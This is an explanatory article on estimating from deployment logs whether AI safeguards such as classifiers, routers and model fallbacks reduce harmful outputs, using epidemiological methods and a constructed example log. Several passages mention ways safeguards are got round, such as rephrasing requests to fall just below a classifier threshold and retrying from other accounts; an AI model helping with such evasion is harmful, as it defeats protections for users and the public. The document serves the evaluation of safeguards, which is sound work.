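# Estimating from deployment logs whether an AI safeguard reduces harmful outputs

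## What deployment logs record and why the simple comparison misleads

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to reduce the harmful outputs of an AI system, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous requests, a safety instruction added to the prompt, or a newer version of the model that refuses more reliably. Developers test safeguards before release on prompts chosen for the purpose, but a safeguard may perform differently with real users. The natural place to look for evidence of how it performs with them is the deployment log, which stores real conversations with the system and records which safeguards were active.

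Comparing how often conversations ended in a harmful output with the safeguard on (the exposed ones) and with it off (the unexposed ones) can make a useful safeguard appear to increase harmful outputs, because developers tend to switch safeguards on where they expect trouble. The comparison would be sound if the safeguard were assigned at random, since the two groups would then differ only by chance in everything else, but developers seldom assign safeguards this way. Epidemiologists have faced the same problem with medicines for decades, and most of the methods for dealing with it come from them and from statisticians.

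### What a log holds

Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service for running AI models, offers a fair example of a commercial log. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, each entry records the time, account, region, request identifier, model, caller's identity, input and output text, and the length of each text. Callers can add their own tags, such as a team name. Logging is off until the customer turns it on.

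That list has no field for guardrails, Amazon's name for its configurable content filters. According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, the customer has to set up a separate audit trail to capture guardrail evaluations. An analyst then has to join the two records. The action field in AWS's *GuardrailTrace* is either INTERVENED or NONE. NONE means the guardrail ran and let the exchange pass, so that conversation was still exposed to the guardrail. Someone who counted only INTERVENED as exposure would be comparing requests the filter acted on with requests it did not, which reveals little about whether having a filter helps.

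Logs also commonly lack risk scores. In Google's Gemini API, which lets other companies' software call Google's models, a customer can set the safety filter to OFF. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* notes that the API then returns no safety metadata, and that OFF is the default for gemini-2.5-flash and later models. The unexposed conversations may therefore lack the scores an analyst would want for matching them with exposed ones, in which case someone has to score the stored text afterward.

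Researchers outside the companies work mostly with public logs, which have their own gaps. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their conversations. They collected 1 million conversations with timestamps, country and state, request headers and a hashed (scrambled) form of each user's IP address. The hashed address is the only indication of who the user was, and it is unreliable because people share networks and change them. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of the later and larger WildChat-4.8M, dropped 3,099 hashed addresses that looked like shared networks, along with their 677,000 conversations, and still treats its user-level results with caution.

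*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) comes closer to what a study of safeguards needs. It includes unsafe conversations and the output of OpenAI's moderation classifier for every message. Some visitors to the website chose their model, while others got two anonymous models picked at random. Comparing models within the random group is close to running an experiment. Among visitors who chose, a difference in harm between two models could come from the models or from the people who chose them.

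### Why developers seldom randomise

Customers often choose their own safeguard settings. Google's *Safety settings* shows developers setting a filter threshold for each category of harm in an individual request. Microsoft lets all Azure customers adjust the severity thresholds of its content filters but requires approval to turn the filters off. A company building a homework helper for children will choose different settings from one building a tool for fraud investigators, and their rates of harmful output would differ even if they chose the same settings.

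Other safeguards are introduced in stages. In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a model that predicts whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18, to apply extra protections for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the model uses the account's age, the hours when the person is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) states that the company defaults to the under-18 version when it is unsure of someone's age. Exposure to the safeguard therefore depends on the date, the person's behaviour and how much OpenAI knows about the account, and each of these could also be correlated with the kind of conversation the person has.

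A developer can also release a safeguard together with a new model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI combined training to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests with further protections against misuse and monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. The company also added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of Astra that involves tools, so there are no external Astra conversations with tools but without this monitoring. The only available comparison is with an older model, which differs from Astra in many other ways.

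The hardest case for a log analysis is a safeguard that responds to danger. One example is OpenAI's routing of sensitive messages in ChatGPT, which already had a router, a component that picks which model will answer. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out a plan to pass a conversation to a reasoning model when the system detected signs of acute distress, even if the user had selected a different model. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering. Later in September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Simon Willison (2025) that the routing worked message by message and that each switch was temporary.

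OpenAI later changed this arrangement. On 3 October 2025 it updated GPT-5 Instant, its faster model, to handle distress better. In its *Model Release Notes* for that day, the company judged that Instant now handled such messages as well as the reasoning model did, and said the router would send them to Instant instead when the user had picked automatic selection or a non-reasoning model. In December OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning models for people on its Free and Go plans.

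Only a small and troubled share of traffic would have set off this router. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Detection is imperfect too. To catch a useful share of the unsafe conversations, the company says, it has to accept some false alarms. Routed messages are thus a mixture of dangerous moments and harmless ones that looked dangerous, while unrouted messages are overwhelmingly recipes, homework and code, plus the dangerous moments that the detector missed. A comparison of harm between the two would very likely make the routed messages look worse, even if the router did its job perfectly. (OpenAI's own claim of a 65–80% reduction in undesired responses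 compares versions of the model instead.)

### A log with a known answer

It is hard to tell how far off a method is on real logs, because nobody knows the true effect. We therefore use a constructed log, where the true effect is known. It contains 100,000 conversations, 10,000 high-risk and 90,000 low-risk. The system judges the risk before it decides whether to turn on the safeguard, and the log records that judgement. The safeguard comes on in 80% of the high-risk conversations and 10% of the low-risk ones, and it halves the rate of harm in both groups. For now, we also assume that every label of "harmful" or "not harmful" is correct.

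| Risk level | Safeguard | Conversations | Harmful outputs | Rate of harm |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High | On | 8,000 | 400 | 5% |
| High | Off | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
| Low | On | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% |
| Low | Off | 81,000 | 162 | 0.2% |
| All | On | 17,000 | 409 | 2.41% |
| All | Off | 83,000 | 362 | 0.44% |

The last two rows show the simple comparison. Harm occurred in 2.41% of conversations with the safeguard and 0.44% of those without it. Anyone who saw only these rows would conclude that the safeguard makes harm 5.5 times as likely, and might well switch it off.

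The reversal occurs because high-risk conversations make up 47% of the exposed group (8,000 of 17,000) but only about 2.4% of the unexposed group (2,000 of 83,000). Each group's overall rate is an average of its high-risk and low-risk rates, weighted by these shares, so the high-risk rate counts for far more in the exposed group. The safeguard halves the rate of harm in high-risk conversations, but the resulting 5% is still 25 times the rate in low-risk conversations without the safeguard. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

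### What would have happened otherwise

To say that the safeguard itself halves harm, we need a definition of its effect that does not depend on which conversations received it. The usual definition gives each conversation two potential outcomes. Y(1) is 1 if the output would be harmful with the safeguard on and 0 otherwise, and Y(0) is defined the same way with the safeguard off. The effect on that conversation is Y(1) − Y(0). The log records only one of these outcomes, because the safeguard was either on or off, so the other has to be inferred from other conversations.

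In the constructed log, we know the rates of harmful outputs both with and without the safeguard. With the safeguard on everywhere, the 10,000 high-risk conversations would produce 500 harmful outputs and the 90,000 low-risk conversations would produce 90, for a total of 590, or 0.59%. With it off everywhere, they would produce 1,000 and 180, for a total of 1,180, or 1.18%. The true average effect is therefore a fall of 0.59 percentage points, whereas the simple comparison gives a rise of 1.97 percentage points.

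Potential outcomes also show where the error comes from. Write A = 1 for exposed conversations and A = 0 for unexposed ones, and E[ ] for an average. The raw difference then splits into two parts:

E[Y(1) | A=1] − E[Y(0) | A=0] = (E[Y(1) | A=1] − E[Y(0) | A=1]) + (E[Y(0) | A=1] − E[Y(0) | A=0])

The first bracket is the effect of the safeguard on the conversations that had it. Without it, those 17,000 conversations would have produced 818 harmful outputs (800 high-risk and 18 low-risk) instead of 409, so the safeguard lowered their rate by 2.41 points, from 4.81% to 2.41%. The second bracket is the difference in harm rates that would have existed between the two groups without the safeguard, which is 4.38 points (4.81% against 0.44%). The sum of −2.41 and 4.38 is the misleading 1.97.

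Risk level is a confounder, meaning it affects both whether the safeguard is on and whether the output is harmful. Confounding can also arise without a risk detector, as when users choose their own language model. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) study logs of such choices in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*. In their example of coding assistants, the difficulty of a codebase may influence both which assistant a programmer chooses and whether the fix works. Comparing raw scores then means comparing self-selected groups of users.

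### The medical parallel

Epidemiologists speak of confounding by indication when the reason for giving a treatment is also a cause of the bad outcome. Doctors often prescribe insulin for late-stage diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack is already high, so insulin can seem to cause heart attacks. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives this example and several others, including antidepressants and suicide. The distortion can be large. *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* describes a Finnish cohort in which a preliminary analysis found that men taking diuretics died of prostate cancer at 2.61 times the rate of non-users. The association was strongest among men who had taken low doses for a year or less before follow-up ended. This pattern fits better with doctors prescribing diuretics to men who were already very ill than with the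 drugs causing the deaths.

A safeguard that a risk detector switches on is in the position of these drugs. It turns up where things are going badly.

Comparing like with like corrects the simple comparison in the constructed log, where the table shows the safeguard halving harm within each risk level. This works because the log records the one factor that drove the decision to apply the safeguard. When a record lacks such a factor, even a careful comparison can mislead. Freemantle, Marston and colleagues (2013) give an example in *Making inferences on treatment effects from real world data*. A randomised trial had shown that the drug spironolactone cut deaths in severe heart failure, with a hazard ratio of 0.70 (roughly, 30% fewer deaths at any given time). They tried to reproduce the result from British general-practice records, matching treated and untreated patients closely on demography,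 other illnesses and other drugs. In the matched groups, spironolactone seemed to raise the risk of death substantially, and the estimate was 6.4 standard errors from the trial's.

The treated patients survived about as well as those in the trial, with just over 80% alive after a year. The problem seems to have been in the untreated comparison group. Freemantle and colleagues think it likely that prescribers had used information about the severity of the illness that was not in the database, so the matching paired sick treated patients with healthier untreated ones. They contrast this with a study of statins whose results were close to the randomised evidence for heart disease and stroke. Doctors tend to prescribe statins using a formula based on long-term risk, and most of the formula's inputs are recorded.

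The contrast applies fairly directly to AI systems, and it gives some reason for optimism because a router acts on a computed score that a developer can store. A human reviewer who escalates a conversation because something feels wrong is more like the heart specialist.

### Conditions for a causal reading

To read an adjusted comparison as the effect of a safeguard, an analyst needs four conditions to hold:

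- The log records every confounder, so that nothing outside it affects both exposure and harm.
- Every kind of conversation had a real chance of being exposed and a real chance of being unexposed (overlap).
- The safeguard is well defined, so that "on" means the same thing throughout, and so does "off".
- There is no spillover between units: the safeguard in one conversation does not change the outcome of another.

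The constructed log meets all four by design, but real systems can fall short. For ChatGPT, a comparison of September with late October 2025 would mix a new model version, a new routing destination and a gradual rollout, so "the safeguard" would have no single meaning. Spillover between conversations is also a problem. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, short notes that carry worrying context from one conversation into later ones, which OpenAI introduced in May 2026. If a safeguard changes Monday's conversation, it may change the note and therefore Tuesday's answers. An analyst might then do better to treat the user as the unit, if the log has the data to distinguish users.

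Two of the conditions can be stated using the propensity score, the probability that a conversation is exposed, given its recorded features. Freemantle and colleagues recount that the statisticians Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin described it in 1983 as a way to account for known confounders. In the constructed log, the score is 0.8 for high-risk conversations and 0.1 for low-risk ones. Overlap means that no score is 0 or 1. If the log also contains every confounder, exposure is as good as random among conversations with the same score, so it is fair to compare exposed and unexposed conversations at that score. The score cannot account for anything missing from the log, which is how the spironolactone study went wrong.

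Here the scores follow from a simple count, but in practice an analyst usually has to estimate them with a model because companies do not routinely keep them. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) explains that systems that choose which content to show people often draw an item at random from a distribution without calculating each item's probability, which would take a lot of computation for a large catalogue. A safeguard that is either on or off has only two options, so computation is a weaker reason for not keeping the scores. But many safeguards involve no random draw. If a safeguard follows a fixed rule, such as firing above a threshold, the scores are exactly 0 or 1 for anyone who knows the rule and its inputs, and overlap fails.

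### Bias and coverage

One way to judge an estimator is by its bias, the gap between the true value and the estimator's average over many hypothetical logs of 100,000 conversations drawn from the same source. The simple comparison would average about +1.97 points, while the true effect is −0.59 points, so its bias is about 2.56 points, more than four times the size of the effect.

Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the interval around the estimate contains the true value. For a 95% interval it should be 95%, and anything less is called undercoverage. In the constructed log, the textbook 95% interval for the raw difference runs from 1.74 to 2.20 points, which is narrow but far from the true value of −0.59. Nearly every repeated sample would give a similar interval, so coverage is almost zero. A larger log makes the problem worse, because with 100 times as many conversations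 the interval would be a tenth as wide and still centred on the wrong number.

Even an unbiased estimate can have a confidence interval with poor coverage. If a few heavy users account for a large part of the log and the formula treats each of their conversations as independent evidence, the interval will usually be too narrow and will miss the true value more often than the stated 5% of the time.

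## Defining the comparison and checking that it can be made

Bias and coverage are both defined relative to a true value, so an analyst has to choose the quantity to estimate, called the estimand, before asking how well a method estimates it. In *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML*, Yang, Gamalo and Fu (2025) set out steps for combining clinical trials with routine medical records, and they put this choice before any choice of data or algorithm. They argue that many later problems come from confusing the question someone wants to answer with one that is convenient to answer with the available data.

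### The trial one would have run

To define the question, epidemiologists describe the randomised trial they would have run if they could, then copy each part of it as closely as the records allow. *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial* (2016), by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, sets out this approach, called target trial emulation. In the trial for the constructed log, the system would assess the risk of each new conversation, a coin toss would decide whether the safeguard comes on, and the researchers would count the harmful outputs. The log has everything except the coin toss, so the analysis has to adjust for risk instead.

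A trial enrols people before it treats them, so an eligibility rule for a log should use only information available before the system decided whether to apply the safeguard. For example, the rule could limit the analysis to English-language conversations on the free plan. It should not require at least three replies, because a user whose first request is refused may leave, and the rule would then exclude many of the conversations in which the safeguard took effect.

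Follow-up in both groups should start at the moment of that decision. Suppose a reviewer can turn a safeguard on partway through a conversation, usually around the fifth message, and the developer closes any conversation as soon as a harmful output appears. Every conversation that receives the safeguard must then have been free of harmful outputs before that point. An analyst who counts harm from the first message credits the safeguard with those earlier harmless messages. Medical researchers call this immortal time bias, because a patient has to survive until treatment starts to count as treated. Yang and colleagues advise that if the start of treatment has no meaningful "time zero", the right conclusion may be that the data cannot support a causal claim.

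"Exposed" should mean that the safeguard was on, whether or not it acted, as with the Bedrock guardrails. The definition also has to specify the classifier version, its threshold and what happens to a flagged request, because blocking a request and passing it to a weaker model are different treatments.

The outcome in the constructed log is whether a conversation contains at least one harmful output. Counting by conversation is safer than counting by message, because a safeguard that cuts conversations short also changes the number of messages. The same judge has to review both groups equally thoroughly. If human reviewers read only the conversations in which the safeguard fired, they will find more harm there partly because those conversations received more scrutiny.

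The remaining choice is whether to express the contrast as a ratio of the two rates or a difference between them. In the constructed log, the ratio is 0.5 for both high-risk and low-risk conversations, but the difference is 5 percentage points for high-risk conversations and 0.1 percentage points for low-risk ones. The average difference therefore depends heavily on which conversations are averaged.

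### Which average serves which decision

The average effect (ATE) and the effect on the exposed (ATT) average the same two differences, but with different shares of high-risk conversations:

ATE = 0.10 × (−5) + 0.90 × (−0.1) = −0.59 percentage points

ATT = (8,000/17,000) × (−5) + (9,000/17,000) × (−0.1) = −2.41 percentage points

Both numbers are correct, and the safeguard is the same in both. A third average, over the 83,000 conversations without the safeguard, is −0.22 points.

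| Conversations in the average | True effect (points) | Harmful outputs prevented | Decision it serves |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| All 100,000 (ATE) | −0.59 | 590 | Run the safeguard everywhere or nowhere |
| 17,000 exposed (ATT) | −2.41 | 409 | Keep it or drop it where it runs now |
| 83,000 unexposed | −0.22 | 181 | Extend it to the rest |

A developer deciding whether the current safeguard is worth keeping needs the ATT. The safeguard now prevents one harmful output for every 42 conversations it covers. Extending it would prevent one for every 459 further conversations, and in each of those it might annoy someone making a harmless request. A team that used the ATT of −2.41 points to justify the extension would overstate its benefit by a factor of about eleven.

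The average treatment effect (ATE) matters most when the choice is between applying the safeguard to everyone and applying it to no one, as when a developer decides whether to add a safety instruction to the prompt for all users.

### What to adjust for and what to leave alone

An analyst should adjust for confounders whose values were fixed before the safeguard decision. In a typical log these would include the risk score, the topic of the opening request, the age of the account, the product and the date. Adjusting for variables that predict harm but don't affect exposure also helps, because it makes the estimate more precise. Variables that affect only exposure, such as which server handled the request during a staged rollout, are better left out. Adjusting for them removes no bias, and it removes accidental variation in exposure that makes the comparison possible.

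Controlling for anything the safeguard can change, such as the reply, a refusal, the user's next message or the length of the conversation, can hide its effect. Suppose the safeguard halves harm in high-risk conversations by making the model refuse half of the requests, picked without regard to how it would have answered them. Of the 8,000 exposed high-risk conversations, 4,000 then end in a refusal, and none of those is harmful. The other 4,000 contain all 400 harmful outputs, a rate of 10%, the same as without the safeguard. An analyst who controlled for refusals would compare only the answered conversations with and without the safeguard, and would find no effect.

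Adjusting for a variable that the treatment affects can make an estimate less reliable than not adjusting at all. In *Constructing g-computation estimators*, Zivich and Lu (2025) simulated a vaccine trial 5,000 times, with 1,000 people each time. Both the vaccine and poor general health, which the analyst did not observe, could cause pain at the injection site, and pain influenced who stayed to the end of the trial. When they compared the people who stayed without adjusting for pain, the 95% interval contained the true effect in 87% of the simulations. When they adjusted for pain as if it were an ordinary confounder, this fell to 2%.

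A person who feels pain after a placebo is more likely to be in poor health, since the vaccine cannot be the cause. Matching vaccinated and unvaccinated people on pain therefore compares healthier people with sicker ones. Zivich and Lu restored coverage to 95% by using pain only to correct for people who left the study, and averaging the predictions separately within the vaccine and placebo groups. So a variable that the treatment affects can be useful in the analysis, but not as a confounder. In a deployment log, a thumbs-down rating or an irritated second message would be closely analogous to the pain.

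Selecting conversations can bias the estimate just as adjusting for the wrong variable can, and it is harder to notice because it may have happened before the analyst received the data. Developers often store flagged conversations for longer than others. Suppose a monitor checks every reply and flags all the harmful ones plus 1% of the harmless ones, and the developer keeps only what the monitor flags. The high-risk part of the log would then contain 476 exposed conversations, 400 of them harmful (84%), and 218 unexposed conversations, 200 of them harmful (92%). A safeguard that halves harm would therefore appear to reduce it only slightly.

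No analysis of such a log alone can recover the effect, because the log doesn't show how many conversations were harmless. If the developer also keeps a random sample of the unflagged conversations and records the sampling rate, the analyst can weight the sample to represent all of them. A flag that the system raises before the safeguard decision is much less of a problem. Keeping only the high-risk conversations in the constructed log narrows the population but leaves the comparison of 5% with 10% unchanged.

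### Blocked users who try again

A person whose request the safeguard blocks can try again in a new conversation, perhaps from another account. Suppose 200 of the people blocked in high-risk conversations do this, and each gets the harmful output in a new high-risk conversation without the safeguard. The exposed rate stays at 5%. The unexposed high-risk group grows from 2,000 conversations to 2,200, and its harmful outputs from 200 to 400, so its rate rises from 10% to 18%.

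The safeguard prevented 200 of the 800 harmful outputs that the exposed conversations would have produced, or one quarter, but an analyst would conclude that it cuts harm in high-risk conversations by almost three-quarters. The retries reduce the real benefit and also inflate the estimate, because they move harmful outputs from the exposed group to the comparison group.

The remedy is to choose a unit large enough to contain the retries, such as a person or a customer organisation. For a person, the outcome could be whether they obtained a harmful output during a week. The safeguard then has to vary between people, so a log in which everyone has some conversations with it and some without can't be used directly for this comparison. Larger units also leave fewer units to compare, which usually widens the uncertainty intervals.

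Even the account can be too small a unit of comparison. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes attacks in which another company collects a model's answers in bulk to train its own. The attackers often work through networks of fraudulent accounts, so blocking one account may only move its requests to another. Anthropic measures success by the amount of data the attackers harvest, which it believes has fallen by 90 to 99%. Moving requests between accounts distorts this total less than it distorts a rate per request or per account, provided the company recognises the replacement accounts as part of the same operation.

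### Overlap

The log has to contain the conversations needed to answer the chosen question. Overlap means that 0 < e(x) < 1 for every x in the population of interest, where e(x) is the propensity score of conversations with recorded features x.

The ATE requires 0 < e(x) < 1, while the ATT requires only e(x) < 1. To learn what the exposed conversations would have been like without the safeguard, an analyst needs unexposed counterparts for each kind of exposed conversation. The log can also contain kinds of conversation that never get the safeguard, such as requests for recipes, because the ATT does not average over them. This makes the ATT more attainable for many safeguards that run on a small part of the traffic.

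The usual check for overlap is to estimate the propensity scores and draw a histogram of them for each group. In the constructed log, each histogram has two bars, at 0.1 and 0.8. Both groups appear at both scores, so overlap holds. A range of scores where only one group appears is a warning sign, as are extreme weights in a weighted analysis.

Histograms can mislead an analyst if the propensity model omits the variable that drives the safeguard. It helps to read the safeguard's rule, or ask the engineer who wrote it, and then count both conversations and harmful outputs for each combination of the variables that the rule uses. The constructed log has 9,000 exposed low-risk conversations, but only nine of them are harmful. Splitting these conversations into ten topics would leave about one harmful output per topic, so most estimates within topics would be close to guesswork.

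Features taken from text make overlap much harder to achieve. An analyst might use a language model to turn each opening request into several hundred numbers, then adjust for all of them in the hope of capturing every confounder. Strict overlap requires every propensity score to be at least some fixed distance from 0 and 1. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2021) shows that this requirement limits how much all the features together can distinguish exposed from unexposed conversations, and that the limit stays the same however many features there are. If each new feature adds a little independent information about exposure, the total eventually passes the limit and strict overlap fails.

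Features that each predict exposure only weakly can together leave exposed conversations with almost no similar unexposed ones. For example, a log might have equal numbers of exposed and unexposed conversations and 100 independent yes-or-no features, each present in 60% of the exposed and 40% of the unexposed. The presence of a single feature makes the odds of exposure only 1.5 to 1. But a typical exposed conversation has 60 of the features and lacks the other 40, which leaves a net 20 in favour of exposure. Its odds of exposure are then 1.5 to the power of 20, or about 3,300 to 1, which is a propensity score of 0.9997.

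Adjusting for more features makes it more plausible that no confounder is missing, but less plausible that there are comparable conversations with and without the safeguard. Analysts can often avoid this tradeoff by adjusting only for what the safeguard's decision depended on. If a router computes a score from the text and acts on that score with some unrelated randomness, adjusting for the score alone removes the confounding. Analysts who do adjust for text should use only text from before the decision. A numerical summary of the whole transcript includes the reply, and a polite refusal identifies an exposed conversation almost perfectly.

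### Fixed thresholds and what to do about them

A classifier that acts above a fixed threshold leaves no overlap in risk level between exposed and unexposed conversations. Suppose the safeguard in the constructed log came on for every high-risk conversation and for no low-risk ones. The log would show 500 harmful outputs in 10,000 exposed conversations and 180 in 90,000 unexposed ones, but it would contain no evidence about high-risk conversations without the safeguard. A regression would still produce an estimate for those conversations by extrapolating from the low-risk ones. Dropping risk level from the analysis would make the histograms show more overlap, but it would bring back all the confounding by risk level.

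An analyst in this position can usually still answer some question, though a different one from the original.

The simplest change is to restrict the population to conversations in which the safeguard might or might not have been applied. *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (Crump, Hotz and colleagues, 2009) suggests a rule of thumb of discarding units with propensity scores below 0.1 or above 0.9. This works when overlap is poor for some conversations and good for others, but the estimate no longer covers the discarded conversations, which may include the most dangerous. If the safeguard is applied whenever a known score crosses a fixed threshold, the rule discards every conversation because every propensity score is 0 or 1.

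Overlap weights make a similar change gradually. *Balancing covariates via propensity score weighting* (Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky, 2018) proposed weighting each exposed unit by 1 − e(x) and each unexposed unit by e(x), so that units with an uncertain assignment count most. In the constructed log, the 8,000 exposed high-risk conversations get a weight of 0.2 each and the 2,000 unexposed ones a weight of 0.8. The weights then total 1,600 for high-risk conversations and 8,100 for low-risk ones in both the exposed and unexposed groups, so the two groups have the same mix of risk. The weighted rates of harm are 0.91% with the safeguard and 1.82% without it, a difference of −0.91 percentage points. This is the correct effect for a population in which 16% of conversations are high-risk, but it is neither the ATE nor the ATT and can be hard to explain to a decision-maker. Overlap weights also can't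 be used when a fixed threshold determines exposure, because there is then no overlap.

For a fixed threshold, the natural comparison is between conversations just above and just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. If a classifier fires at a score of 0.80, requests that scored 0.79 and 0.81 are probably very similar, but only those at 0.81 trigger the safeguard. The analyst estimates the rate of harm as the score approaches the threshold from each side and takes the difference. This requires that the rate would change smoothly with the score if there were no safeguard, and that people cannot steer their requests to one side. The second condition is more likely to fail for AI safeguards than in most settings where economists use the method, because an attacker can rephrase a request until it gets through. Determined attackers would then pile up just below the threshold and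 make the safeguard look more effective than it is. An excess of requests at 0.79 would be a sign of this.

The result applies to requests near the threshold. A developer can use it to decide whether to move the threshold slightly, but it provides little evidence about requests that score 0.99.

A developer who has already moved the threshold can take the requests whose treatment changed and compare their rate of harmful outputs before and after the move. If the threshold fell from 0.9 to 0.8 on 1 March, requests scoring between 0.8 and 0.9 went without the safeguard in February and had it in March. Their rate may also have changed for other reasons, such as a new technique spreading among attackers. Requests scoring below 0.8 went without the safeguard in both months, so the change in their rate gives an estimate of the effect of those other reasons. The analyst can subtract it from the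 change in the higher band, assuming that both rates would have changed by the same amount if the threshold had stayed at 0.9.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how these problems combine. According to the announcement, classifiers screen for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. When a classifier flags a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously and expected them to flag some harmless requests.

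Comparing sessions that fell back to Opus 4.8 with those that did not would repeat the mistake of the simple comparison, because the fallback sessions are full of hacking and virology while the others are full of ordinary office work and programming. An analyst cannot adjust for the classifier's verdict, because it fully determines which model answers.

A safeguard can also act without triggering a fallback. Willison (2026) quoted a passage from Anthropic about separate safeguards against using Claude to develop competing models. These safeguards make the model less helpful, for example by modifying the prompt, without switching models or telling the user. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. An analyst relying on visible fallbacks would wrongly count those conversations as ones where no safeguard acted.

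As a source of unexposed conversations, Claude Mythos 5 has the advantage of being the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, so a difference in harm could not come from a difference in ability. But few people could use it. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5, without the cyber safeguards, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology safeguards. Overlap fails for members of the public because they had no chance of getting either version, and adjusting for the content of requests cannot show how they would have behaved with Mythos 5.

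Restricting the comparison to organisations that used both models would probably still leave confounding within each organisation, because they would presumably turn to Mythos 5 for exactly the tasks that Fable's classifiers interrupt. The analyst would also need to define harmful outputs carefully, since working code that exploits a software flaw may be harmful if given to a stranger but routine for a company testing its own systems.

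Tests avoid these problems because the tester can give the same task to both models. In Anthropic's cyber evaluations, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Fable 5, which performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers detected the tasks and triggered the fallback. This is good evidence that the safeguard works on those tasks. But the launch announcement describes cyber evaluations in which nobody tried to evade the classifiers, and some real users will try.

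### The August loosening

At launch, Fable's biology classifiers caught almost every biology query. Anthropic relaxed them on 7 August 2026, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that fallbacks on biology fell by about 85% in testing. After the change, questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework mostly reached Fable, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback.

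Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. A score of 0.8 from the old version may not mean the same as 0.8 from the new one, so nobody can identify the affected requests by a range of scores, as they could if Anthropic had only moved the threshold. Someone with access to the stored requests would have to run both versions on requests from before and after the change and sort the requests as follows.

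| Old classifier | New classifier | Before 7 August | After 7 August | What the comparison offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Passes | Fallback | Fable answers | Effect of the fallback on released requests |
| Flags | Flags | Fallback | Fallback | None |
| Passes | Passes | Fable answers | Fable answers | Change over time without any change in treatment |
| Passes | Flags | Fable answers | Fallback | The reverse change, probably in few requests |

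The first row gives the effect of the fallback on requests that Anthropic chose to release because it considered them benign. Harm among them should be very rare with or without a fallback. The comparison can therefore help show whether the loosening let anything dangerous through, which is what Anthropic most needs to know about that decision. Finding no harmful output in 100,000 released requests would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 100,000. The change provides no evidence about the requests in the second row, for which the safeguard matters most.

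Three practical difficulties remain. Flagged requests fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 in June but to Opus 5 by August, so the analyst should use only the weeks after that switch. The users may also have changed, since doctors and students who had given up on Fable for biology had a reason to come back. The analyst also has little time, because the rules Anthropic announced at launch for business customers' data say that it deletes Fable traffic after 30 days in almost all cases. By early September, almost no earlier business requests would be left to run through the new classifier.

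### The contractor exchanges

None of these comparisons includes evidence of what a model does with a dangerous request when no classifier intervenes. Anthropic accidentally produced a large amount of this evidence. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes what happened, based on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and converse with Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a detailed commentary on the same document, gives the same figures and cause, and places the account in section 4.5.8.2.2.

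Anthropic later had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message that a person had sent in the raw transcripts. According to Constantin, it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the models' defences. The remaining 62 were unexplained, or about one for every two million exchanges.

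The difference between that figure and the rate in public traffic, where the classifiers were running, would not measure the effect of the classifiers. Contractors write what they are paid to write, and some were instructed to ask for dangerous things. Sonnet 5 also examined the requests, whereas the outcome of interest is a harmful reply. A low count of dangerous requests means that few contractors asked for help with weapons, but it does not measure how often the models would have given that help.

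Anthropic could do a better analysis of the transcripts by running the blocking classifiers over the stored exchanges and finding the ones they would have stopped. Those exchanges went ahead, so the replies exist and a judge can label them. The labels give the outcome without the safeguard, Y(0), for high-scoring requests, which is normally unobserved because a fixed threshold blocks those requests. The outcome with the safeguard, Y(1), is 0 for these exchanges because a blocked request gets no reply. The share of these exchanges with a harmful reply is therefore the reduction that blocking would have achieved among them, leaving aside contractors who would have rephrased the request and tried again.

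Applying the result from contractors to the public also requires assuming that the same conversation with the same model version and settings carries the same risk whoever typed it. This is more plausible than the equivalent assumption in medicine, because a language model responds to the text and settings it receives, while two patients with the same records may differ in ways that affect their response to a drug. An analyst could estimate the rate of harmful replies to each kind of request from contractors, then weight those rates by how common each kind is among the public. This would work only for kinds of request that contractors made. For example, there might be no contractor who spread a weapons project over months of innocent-looking questions.

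## Measuring harm when the labels contain errors

So far, every output in the constructed log has had a correct label. In a real log, a judge (a classifier, a language model or a person) decides which outputs were harmful, and every judge makes mistakes. Even a judge that is right about 99% of the time can make a safeguard that halves harm look almost useless.

### Where the labels come from

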